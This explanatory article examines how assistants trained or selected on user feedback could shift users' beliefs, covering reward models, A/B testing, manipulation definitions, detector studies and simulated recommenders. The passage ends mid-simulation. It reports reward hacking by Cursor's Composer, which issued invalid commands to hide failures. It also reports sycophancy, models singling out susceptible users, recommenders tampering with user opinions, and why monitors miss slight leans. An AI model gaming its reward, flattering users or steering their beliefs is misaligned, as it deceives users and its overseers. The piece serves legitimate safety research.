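# User feedback as an optimization pressure on what people believe

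## How an assistant learns from its users after release

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model (a program that produces text word by word) that a company has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers keep changing an assistant after its release, guided partly by user feedback, which is any user reaction used to improve the model. Some feedback is explicit, such as a click on a thumbs-up button. Other feedback is implicit in what users do next, such as returning the following day, continuing the conversation, or rephrasing a question because the answer missed the point.

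People also ask assistants about their health, politics and how to interpret the news, and the answers can change what they believe. If developers keep the changes that users react well to, and those reactions depend partly on what users believe, the process might shift opinions across a population of users. This could happen without anyone intending it and without any single conversation looking manipulative. Researchers first raised this worry about recommender systems, which choose what a social media feed shows next. Unlike these systems, assistants write their own material.

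### Post-training and reward signals

Developers build an assistant in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it works for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model to imitate good answers, some from people and some from other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-rated answers more likely and low-rated ones less likely.

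The rating used as the reward signal can come from a rule, such as whether a piece of code runs, from another model's judgement, or from users. Developers usually combine several of these sources. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 when they trained versions of Meta's chatbot. They then added a score for user reactions, weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, to see what changed.

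A training run of this kind needs ratings for upwards of a million answers, far too many for people to supply as it goes along. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of human choices between pairs of answers and train a preference model to predict them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, who worked on Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, used the standard form. The preference model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

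1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A model scores each response, and the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person will choose one over the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Once the predictions fit the recorded choices, the score can replace the person's judgment during reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict single reactions, for instance whether the user would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Neither kind of model has an input for what the user came to believe, so a belief can affect the score only through the user's choice or reaction.

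### Three routes from a reaction to a changed assistant

Memory is the most local route, because its effects stay within one user's account. The assistant stores notes about a user or keeps earlier conversations, and the software gives them to the model along with the next question, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A model can often work out from a complaint in the conversation how to do better, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the complaint is no longer in view. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory worsened sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy), though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

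A second method pools the reactions of many users and changes the model weights they all share. Han and colleagues used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, trained a model to predict hearts, and used its predictions as the extra reward described above. In a live test, the version that rewarded predicted hearts most heavily drew 28% more hearts than the version that didn't reward them.

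The reward based on hearts scores one reply at a time, but it was chosen for training partly because hearts were linked to later return visits. Among new users, a heart rate ten percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, a stronger link than for thumbs-up. This is a correlation and does not show that hearts bring people back.

The remaining route is selection through A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to a new version or the current one and compares the two groups on aggregate metrics. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic and read the results after a week. They reported engagement breadth, which is how regularly users engaged at all, and engagement depth, which is the amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in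 July 2024 improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Choosing between versions of an assistant by testing them on users forms an outer loop around training. The versions can differ for any reason, such as new data, a reworded instruction or a warmer tone, and the winner is adopted along with all its side effects. This is a crude form of optimization, since each test settles one decision while training draws on a vast number of rated answers. But a week of use includes effects that appear only in later conversations, which a score for a single reply leaves out. Researchers have used simulations to examine whether an outer loop can therefore favour models that change their users.

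### Reinforcement learning from human interaction

Heart and thumb ratings carry little information. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Meta that learns from what users type next. The method, called reinforcement learning from human interaction, has six steps.

1. A language model sorts user messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Follow-up messages fall into four types: new requests, renewed attempts with feedback ("Could you provide more details?"), bare repeats, and praise. Renewed attempts with feedback made up 26.5% of all user messages. Praise made up 1.25%.
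2. A model reads each user's history and writes a short persona, for example that this person likes statistics and concrete evidence.
3. Where a user gave feedback, the model revises the answer that prompted it. The revision and the original become a training pair, with the revision marked as the better one.
4. Many requests draw no feedback. For these the model writes 64 candidate answers, and a reward model that takes the persona into account scores them. The top and bottom candidates form a pair.
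5. Filters throw out revisions that score below the original, along with other low-quality pairs.
6. An update to the weights makes the better answer of each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate scoring during the update. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y) for the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. With y⁺ as the better answer and y⁻ as the worse, training pushes up

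log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)],

where every probability is conditional on the conversation so far and on the persona. The frozen copy serves as the reference point: what counts is how far the model has moved towards y⁺ and away from y⁻ since training began.

Jin and colleagues started from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A stronger AI model acting as judge preferred its answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after training on the revisions. Ten human participants, who each compared 50 pairs, preferred the retrained model to the starting one in 72.6% of cases. Most of the improvement depended on filtering, because real users' feedback contains a good deal that is harmful, inconsistent or irrelevant. On the judge's test, the method gained 23.4 points over its starting point with filters and 2.5 without them.

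The third step matters most for what people believe. A user who spots an error and a user who insists on a falsehood can send messages of the same form, and in both cases the procedure calls for a revision that meets the objection. The reward model in the filter then determines whether a mistaken revision is kept. The personas could have a similar effect. The preferences Jin and colleagues tabulated concern style (level of expertise, length, tone, structure), but a persona is free text, and nothing in the method as described keeps a user's opinions out of it.

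The experiment could not have shifted anyone's views, because it used logs of conversations that had already ended. Jin and colleagues propose a live version, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations, and expect large gains from it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also tested its method on WildChat. The method compares a model's original answer with what it would have said after seeing the user's next message. The paper described the field as still lacking effective ways to learn directly from such interactions.

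### Models that companies update from live use

The coding tool Cursor retrains its model, Composer, on feedback from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, runs automatic tests, and releases the new version to users. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

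The same account shows how readily training can lead a model to exploit gaps in a reward. Because the system at first discarded any session containing an invalid command, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize code it had not written. The engineers caught both problems and changed the reward. They argue that live use makes such tricks harder to get away with, since people who are trying to get work done will complain. That seems right for code, which fails visibly, but people whose opinions have drifted have no such failure to notice.

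Meta's social chatbots learned in a slower loop, with 15 versions in about 15 months. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. Nie and colleagues also tried predicted user reactions as a reward, but decided that the model could exploit them too easily in reinforcement learning, so they used them only to help choose which sample answers to train on. Real users still supplied the conversations for training and took part in the A/B tests. Training on conversations with the latest version instead of earlier versions raised engagement depth by 10.6%.

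### What companies have confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed two of the routes for ChatGPT. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model was too sycophantic. It has also said that it tests candidate models on a small share of users and looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It also said that it had changed how it uses feedback, but did not explain how. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one component of GPT-5 learned from users continuously. This router, which decides which model should answer a question but does not write the answer itself, trains on signals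 that include users switching models.

xAI has confirmed less. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports a silent two-week rollout in which the new version won 64.78% of blind comparisons with the old one on live traffic, while the reward models it describes for training were other AI models.

OpenAI watches return visits and includes usage patterns in its tests, so return visits plausibly decide which version of a general assistant ships, but the company has not said so. None of these accounts describes a general-purpose chatbot whose own weights change every few hours the way Composer's do. The companies also do not report measuring what their users believe, before or after an update.

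### The argument in five premises

The case for concern can now be put as an argument whose parts can fail separately.

1. Developers train or select the assistant on user reactions.
2. Those reactions depend on what users believe.
3. The assistant's answers change what users believe.
4. The learning process can find answers whose effect on beliefs raises the score.
5. Each resulting change passes a review that examines conversations one at a time.

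The company accounts support premise 1, more strongly for some products than for others, and give some support to premise 5. Before a launch in 2025, OpenAI ran automatic tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety evaluations and A/B tests. The first three examine what the model writes and the last measures how users react, so all four could miss a slow change in users' opinions. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about people, and the size of the effects matters as much as whether they exist. Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. Composer's broken commands show that training on live use can find an unintended way to score well, but they exploited the software that computes the reward, and changing a person's mind is a less direct way to raise the score.

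People often confuse two conclusions about how this process affects users' beliefs. The strong conclusion is that it produces an incentivized shift, a change in belief that the learning process favours because the change itself raises the score. Suppose one version of an assistant makes its users slightly more distrustful of newspapers, and they consult the assistant more often as a result. An A/B test on return visits would then favour that version because of the new belief. The weak conclusion is that the process produces an incidental shift, a change in belief that is a by-product of answers that score well for some other reason. Suppose users give more thumbs-up to replies that agree with their hunches about rent control. Training makes the assistant more agreeable, and the users grow surer of their hunches. The assistant would have learned to agree even if they hadn't, because their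 added certainty did not raise the score.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let b₀ be a user's belief before the first of two conversations, a₁ and a₂ the answers, and b₁ the belief after the first answer. If R is the reaction that an answer gets from a person with a given belief, the total score is

R(a₁, b₀) + R(a₂, b₁).

The first answer affects this sum directly through the first term and indirectly through b₁ in the second. An incentivized shift requires a learning process that responds to the indirect effect. A myopic learner optimizes only the immediate reaction, so any change it causes in b₁ is incidental. This distinction is less clear within a single exchange, because users react after they have read the answer. A reply may earn a thumbs-up by convincing the user that it is correct, in which case even a myopic learner is rewarded for changing the user's mind.

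The weak conclusion does not need premise 4, and sometimes it does not need premise 2 either. If users reward a confident tone whatever they believe, and confidence persuades, their beliefs still shift. The weak conclusion is therefore easier to establish. Comparing what users believe under two versions of an assistant would be enough to show a shift. To show that the shift was incentivized, an experimenter would have to block the effect on beliefs, for instance by scoring each answer only on feedback from people the assistant had not yet influenced, and find that training no longer favoured the answers that caused the shift.

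## Influence that no single conversation reveals

Anyone who reviews an assistant's conversations for improper influence needs a standard for what counts as improper, because influence includes anything that changes what a person believes, wants or does, and people often consult an assistant hoping to change their own minds. Reviewers therefore look for manipulation. The argument's fifth premise, that each change passes a review of single conversations, depends on whether opinions can shift without anything a reviewer would recognise as manipulative.

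### Definitions of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it, even if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. Persuasion means offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate, and coercion means restricting someone's options until only one is rational.

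Susser and colleagues locate the harm of manipulation in the process rather than the outcome. In their view, someone whom an app has secretly steered into eating better is healthier but has lost some autonomy, because they acted for reasons they cannot recognise as their own. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical work can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

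Manipulation is not always hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that people call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are usually obvious to the target. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as a form of pressure. Others treat it as trickery that leads a person into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to a minor consideration. This kind of trickery does not require false statements, so an assistant could engage in it even if every sentence it produced passed a fact-check.

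These definitions assume a human manipulator. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, asked how to apply the idea to systems that learn manipulative behaviour without any designer wanting it. They describe four properties on which a definition could draw:

- An incentive exists if changing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
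- A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm means that the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine these into a single definition, because each has problems. An incentive may go unused if the system has had too little training to exploit it. Harm has to be measured against a baseline, and if that baseline is what the person believed beforehand, every news story that taught a reader something would count as harmful. A more sensible baseline is the natural shift, which is how the person would have changed without the system's steering, but someone must then decide what "without" means and which departures are acceptable.

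### Whether manipulation needs intent

Intent is the hardest of the four to apply to a machine. Carroll and colleagues argue that a definition without it is too broad. A system that tries actions at random might once do something covert and harmful that its objective happens to reward, but if it does not do so consistently, the behaviour looks more like an accident than manipulation. Keeping intent in the definition requires a way to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on one. Some proposals compare an action with its alternatives in light of the system's goals and expectations, which are hard to determine in a language model. Another tests behaviour by changing how the system's actions affect a person and observing whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence.

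Philosophers have loosened the requirement of intent for people as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that manipulators need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means, and may be unaware that they have that aim. It also discusses an algorithm that keeps whichever variations of a platform's interface increase some target behaviour, much like a series of A/B tests. Such an algorithm could well produce features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could conclude that manipulation never required intent, or that the algorithm doesn't manipulate because nobody intended the result. Michael Klenk takes a position between these, defining manipulation as influence exercised without regard to whether the method reveals good reasons to the person.

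Lawyers face the same question under the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to distinguish systematic manipulation from a chance occurrence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could infer a system's intent from its designers' aims, or could ask instead whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence cases.

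Klenk's account best fits selection by user ratings. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone, but not whether it gave good reasons or merely sounded right. The choice of account affects who is to blame and which laws apply, but not whether opinions move.

### Three test cases

Suppose a user believes that people use only a tenth of their brains, and an assistant replies that scans show activity throughout the brain. The user's belief may change completely, but this is still persuasion, because the assistant states its claim openly and gives a reason the user can check. The assistant may even have an incentive to change the belief, if users reward answers that teach them something. Some researchers avoid defining harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring program would then count as manipulative for choosing exercises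 that improve a student's mathematics.

An assistant that always agrees is a harder case. What it asserts is in plain view, but the user does not know that it would also have agreed with the opposite opinion. Its agreement is therefore worthless as evidence, and a user who treats it as a second opinion grows more certain without good reason. That counts as trickery in the wide sense. It also meets most of Susser and colleagues' definition, because the influence is hidden and exploits people's liking for agreement, but it lacks intent unless one attributes intent to the developer. A single conversation may not reveal the habit, since the user may happen to be right. A reviewer can expose it by asking the same question twice, with a different opinion attached each time, and comparing the replies.

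Suppose an assistant can explain rent control by mentioning the benefit to sitting tenants first and the possible loss of rental housing second, or by making the same accurate statements in the reverse order. Users rate one order slightly higher, so training makes it the usual one, and readers come away with a slightly different impression of the policy. Order and framing can matter. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients choose an operation more often when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate.

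One defence of the rent control assistant is that some fact has to come first. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of deliberate framing with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse shoving a rival out of the door. The assistant's case differs because nobody is deliberately pushing users towards a view. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation excludes it for lack of intent, while Klenk's seems to include it. Harm doesn't settle the matter either, since supporters and opponents of rent control will disagree about whether the shift did any. Because the definitions disagree about this kind of case, a reviewer with a list of manipulative tactics would probably pass every one of these answers.

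### How ratings detect what a reader cannot

Even a small preference among users can guide the choice between phrasings. Suppose 60.0% of users approve of one phrasing and 60.6% approve of another that leans toward one side of an issue. Users' existing opinions could produce this gap. If 60% of users like the lean and approve 3 points more often because of it, while the other 40% dislike it and approve 3 points less often, the leaning answer gains 1.8 points and loses 1.2, a net gain of 0.6.

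Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a standard rule for how many people an A/B test needs. For an approval rate p and a difference d between two versions, the number of ratings for each version is about

n = 16p(1 − p) / d².

The term p(1 − p) measures how much individual ratings vary, and dividing by d² means that halving the difference quadruples the number needed. The 16 comes from two conventions. A test at the 5% significance level reports a difference in only one case in twenty when there is none, and a test with 80% power finds a real difference of size d four times out of five. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 16. For the two phrasings,

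n = 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.006² ≈ 107,000.

The test therefore needs about 213,000 ratings in all. Large companies routinely run experiments on this scale. Kohavi and colleagues report that Microsoft runs 100,000 A/B tests a year and that effects are typically below 1% in relative terms, which is about the size of the gap here. One of their own experiments tested the shape of buttons on a theme park's website, with over 1.4 million users in each version.

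The number of replies an assistant would need to collect the ratings depends on the kind of feedback. If users clicked on one reply in a thousand, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot, the test would need more than 200 million replies about rent control. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, because every user continues, rephrases or leaves. A habit of wording that runs across many topics, such as putting benefits before drawbacks, would also draw ratings from all of them.

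Training can act on a difference in ratings before it is statistically significant. A process that keeps whichever phrasing has scored higher so far would choose the 60.6% phrasing about 81% of the time after 10,000 ratings of each, and about 61% after 1,000. Over many small choices, odds like these push the phrasing in a consistent direction.

A person reading transcripts would find almost no evidence of the influence, because each answer is accurate and presents its points in an order that a fair-minded writer might have chosen. Even a reader who counted approvals in 200 conversations from each version would expect 120 in one and 121 in the other, but chance alone would move either count by about seven.

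A monitor can apply the same statistics to the answers themselves, without waiting for ratings. Suppose training has raised the share of rent control answers with the favoured order from 50% to 60%. The formula then gives 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1², or 400 answers from each version. This is far fewer than the A/B test needs, because the share has changed by 10 percentage points while approval differs by only 0.6. A developer could run this check before release by giving both versions the same questions.

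It is hard to know what a monitor should count, because someone has to choose a topic, such as rent control, and a feature of wording, such as the order of the facts, from a vast number of possibilities. A monitor that checked 1,000 features at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed, so it would need a stricter threshold or a repeat test on fresh answers. The count also shows only a change in wording, not any effect on readers.

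### Small leans and concentrated harm

Reviewers can miss a harmful change if it is slight everywhere, like the wording on rent control, or if it is severe but affects only a few users. An assistant might give sound answers to nearly everyone but encourage a delusion in the rare user who responds well to it. Language models trained on simulated approval have learned to treat susceptible users differently in this way, even when they made up only 2% of users.

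Concentrated harm is obvious to anyone who reads the right transcript, but that transcript is hard to find. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones, and a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Automatic searches for warning signs can reduce the number of transcripts to read. Averages are little help, because if one user in 10,000 moved by 50 points on a 100-point scale of belief, the population average would move by only 0.005 points.

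Unlike concentrated harm, a small lean can show up in averages over many answers or many users, but not in transcripts read one at a time, because none of them contains a violation. If everyone moved by one point, the average would too. Only the small lean satisfies the fifth premise exactly, because concentrated harm escapes notice when the sample misses it but would fail review if it were sampled.

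A slight change in each person can still matter in total. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) designed their experiments at Google DeepMind around minor harms, partly because such harms may become large across a society. They also note that the AI Act's prohibition applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely. A slant that harms each reader very little could fall below that threshold however many people it reached.

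### Manipulative language as a poor guide to belief change

A company might use software to scan conversations for manipulative tactics instead of measuring people's beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such detectors track changes in those beliefs. In its study, named PUPPET, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o. In some conditions the researchers gave the model manipulative tactics and a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial. They also varied whether the model had a profile of the user.

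A participant who asked whether to start investing, for example, might talk to a model with a hidden commercial goal. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, in this case that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk. They rated it again after exchanging five to ten messages with the model. The average change was 3.3 points, but individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22.

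Shen and colleagues ran four existing methods for judging manipulation or persuasion on the transcripts and compared the results with how much each person's beliefs changed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Results from a detector of mental manipulation correlated with belief change at −0.02, and those from a detector developed for courtroom dialogue at 0.04. The only significant correlation was a weak 0.137, for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was. Some conversations contained manipulative language but didn't change people's beliefs, and others changed beliefs without triggering a detector.

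Noise in self-reported ratings, which pushes correlations towards zero, cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked language models directly how far each person's belief would change, the predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The models also had each person's starting rating, which probably helped, since someone near the top of the scale can hardly go higher. Even so, the result suggests that a transcript contains some information about its effect on beliefs that detectors of tactics miss.

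Akbulut and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a study of 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. They told Gemini 3 Pro to argue covertly for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

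In both studies, the researchers wrote the hidden goal into the model's instructions, and the experiments were short. Neither study tested a model that had learned a slight bias from user ratings. Their results still undermine the assumption that a conversation without manipulative tactics doesn't change beliefs, and they support measuring beliefs directly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) takes this approach to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can protect users from it.

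Measuring beliefs takes more people than measuring wording. For ratings on a scale, the sample-size formula uses the square of the standard deviation in place of p(1 − p). Shen and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 22 points, so detecting a one-point difference in average belief change between two versions of an assistant would take 16 × 22², or about 7,700 people for each version.

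## When a learning system gains by changing its users

The argument's fourth premise is that the learning process can find answers whose effect on people's beliefs raises the score. This would explain why training would make an assistant shift people's opinions, and not just why a reviewer might miss it. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on simulated recommender systems, where they can read every user's opinions directly and rerun the same population with a different learner.

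### Auto-induced distributional shift

A system that recommends news articles by predicting clicks can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's input data that its own outputs cause. The mix of users may change, for instance if inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put moderates off. Individual users may also change, as when seeing a false story makes it seem more believable. A survey of current users could find more extreme opinions in both cases, although in the first case nobody has changed their mind.

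The changes a system causes in its own data can be useful. A system that warns drivers of collisions prevents some of the crashes it predicts, which is what its designers want. The designers of a news recommender want it to predict people's interests, but a score that counts only accuracy rewards it just as much for changing them.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

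If some kinds of readers are hard to predict, a learning system has an incentive to drive them away, because its accuracy would rise once they left. A system that has no data on how its recommendations affect who comes back cannot respond to this incentive, so the incentive stays hidden. A system that has this data might still not act on the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

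Premise 4 requires an incentive that training reveals. A finding that today's system does not change its users' opinions would not rule out such an incentive, because a larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to pursue it.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

Most reinforcement learning weighs future rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The learner maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

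where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its value. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts and the learner is myopic. Myopic training looks like a sure way to hide the incentive to change users, because a changed user pays off only later.

Krueger and colleagues checked this with two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and training penalizes the squared error, so the best prediction for both numbers in any single round is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. This raises the expected error in the current round by at least 0.25 and lowers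 it in the next round by the first number's variance. If the variance is 1, an increase of about 0.25 now brings a decrease of 1 in the next round, but a learner that counts only the current round should never make that prediction.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The agent scores −½ per round if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. A myopic agent should defect, so cooperating fails the test by showing that the learner has responded to the later benefit.

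Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. It regularly ranks them by performance, replaces the weakest 20% with copies of the strongest 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic and the reward was the same, but large populations with frequent selection often failed both tests.

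One reason is that selection depends on results that a learner's own earlier behaviour has affected. An agent that cooperated in the previous round collects its full point just as the ranking takes place. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop that maximized the total reward between one selection and the next. As they expected, it failed the prisoner's dilemma test only when that interval was longer than one step.

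Population-based training failed even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its reward tends to be higher, and selection favours it even without accounting for future rewards. The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. With γ = 0 and no outer loop, Q-learning agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. But those runs used an artificial starting point, and without it the agents always learned to defect.

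### Context swapping and a simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner changes one copy for later gain, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. In both unit tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training. The exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

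The researchers next simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender picks an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Write g for the loyalty of that type of user and w for their interest in the top article. After each visit,

g increases by 0.03 × w, and w increases by 0.003,

and the simulation rescales the user's interests so that their overall size stays the same. Users who like what they see come back more often, and everyone becomes more interested in whatever appears at the top.

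The researchers had written change into the rules, so users changed under every recommender. To test whether selection would increase this change, they compared 20 recommenders that underwent selection every ten steps with 20 that did not. The recommenders under selection became accurate sooner, and their users' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and usually only one type remained after a few hundred steps.

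Better accuracy does not fully explain the difference. When accuracy was above 60%, recommenders under selection changed their users more than equally accurate recommenders that were not under selection. Below 60%, they changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive. The result also required a roughly even mix of users at the start and loyalties that changed faster than interests.

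Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge as their users change, and the best recommendation in one copy may be poor in another. A company that rotated its users among several versions of an assistant could have the same problem if each version had adapted to different people.

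### How closely A/B tests resemble the outer loop

Choosing versions of an assistant by A/B test resembles population-based training in several ways. Users normally stay with one version throughout the test, so a version that changes its users benefits from the change. If developers build the next version on the winner, the winner's weights carry over. By the end of a week-long test, most of a version's conversations may be with people it has already influenced, which is similar to the correlation in the unit tests.

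The selection is much weaker, however. Meta updated its social chatbots about once a month, whereas selection among the simulated recommenders happened every ten steps. Population-based training failed the unit tests only with large populations and short intervals, but A/B testing compares a handful of versions over months. A week-long test also misses any change in belief that takes longer than a week to affect users' behaviour. A/B testing could therefore favour a version for its effect on beliefs, but only if one of the few candidates happened to have a large enough effect.

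Automation could add candidates and shorten the intervals. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The system learns every day from immediate clicks but was evaluated on whether people came back, and it raised seven-day retention by 3.73% in a 30-day A/B test. *EvoRec* (2026) reports 50 rounds of automated changes to a recommender, followed by a seven-day test on live users. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), AI agents propose ranking settings based on the best past ones and test them on live traffic. If developers managed assistants this way, the process would be closer to the simulated outer loop than today's occasional releases are.

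### User tampering

Population-based training revealed an incentive in learners that were supposed to be myopic. A long-horizon learner can respond to the same incentive without that outer training loop, because its objective includes later rewards. Companies have commercial reasons to build such learners. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trained a recommender to maximize the return from whole sessions and estimated that it served users better over time than standard methods. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that values an item partly for the listening habits it might create, so changing what users do is part of the design.

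Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined what could happen when such a system recommends political content. They drew a causal diagram with this path through it:

recommendation → opinion → response to a later recommendation → reward.

The recommender never observes the user's opinion. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Their level of interest in politics isn't in the records, but recommendations can change it.

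User tampering is learnable, in their terms, if a recommender can affect users' opinions and would earn more reward by doing so. A recommender exploits it if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Telling an incentivized shift from an incidental one requires this comparison.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulation in which five users each receive 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing content and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing content. The moderately left-wing user starts at 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing content. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user prefers the centrist source.

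When the recommender showed partisan users something from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's content rose by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75%. This assumption was loosely based on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarize people. The recommender earned a point for each click and used Q-learning with γ = 0.999. It could observe only how many items it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked.

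For most of the first quarter of the session, the trained recommender tried out left-wing and centrist content on a left-wing user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing content, although the user rarely clicked on it. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing content, which the user was now more likely to click.

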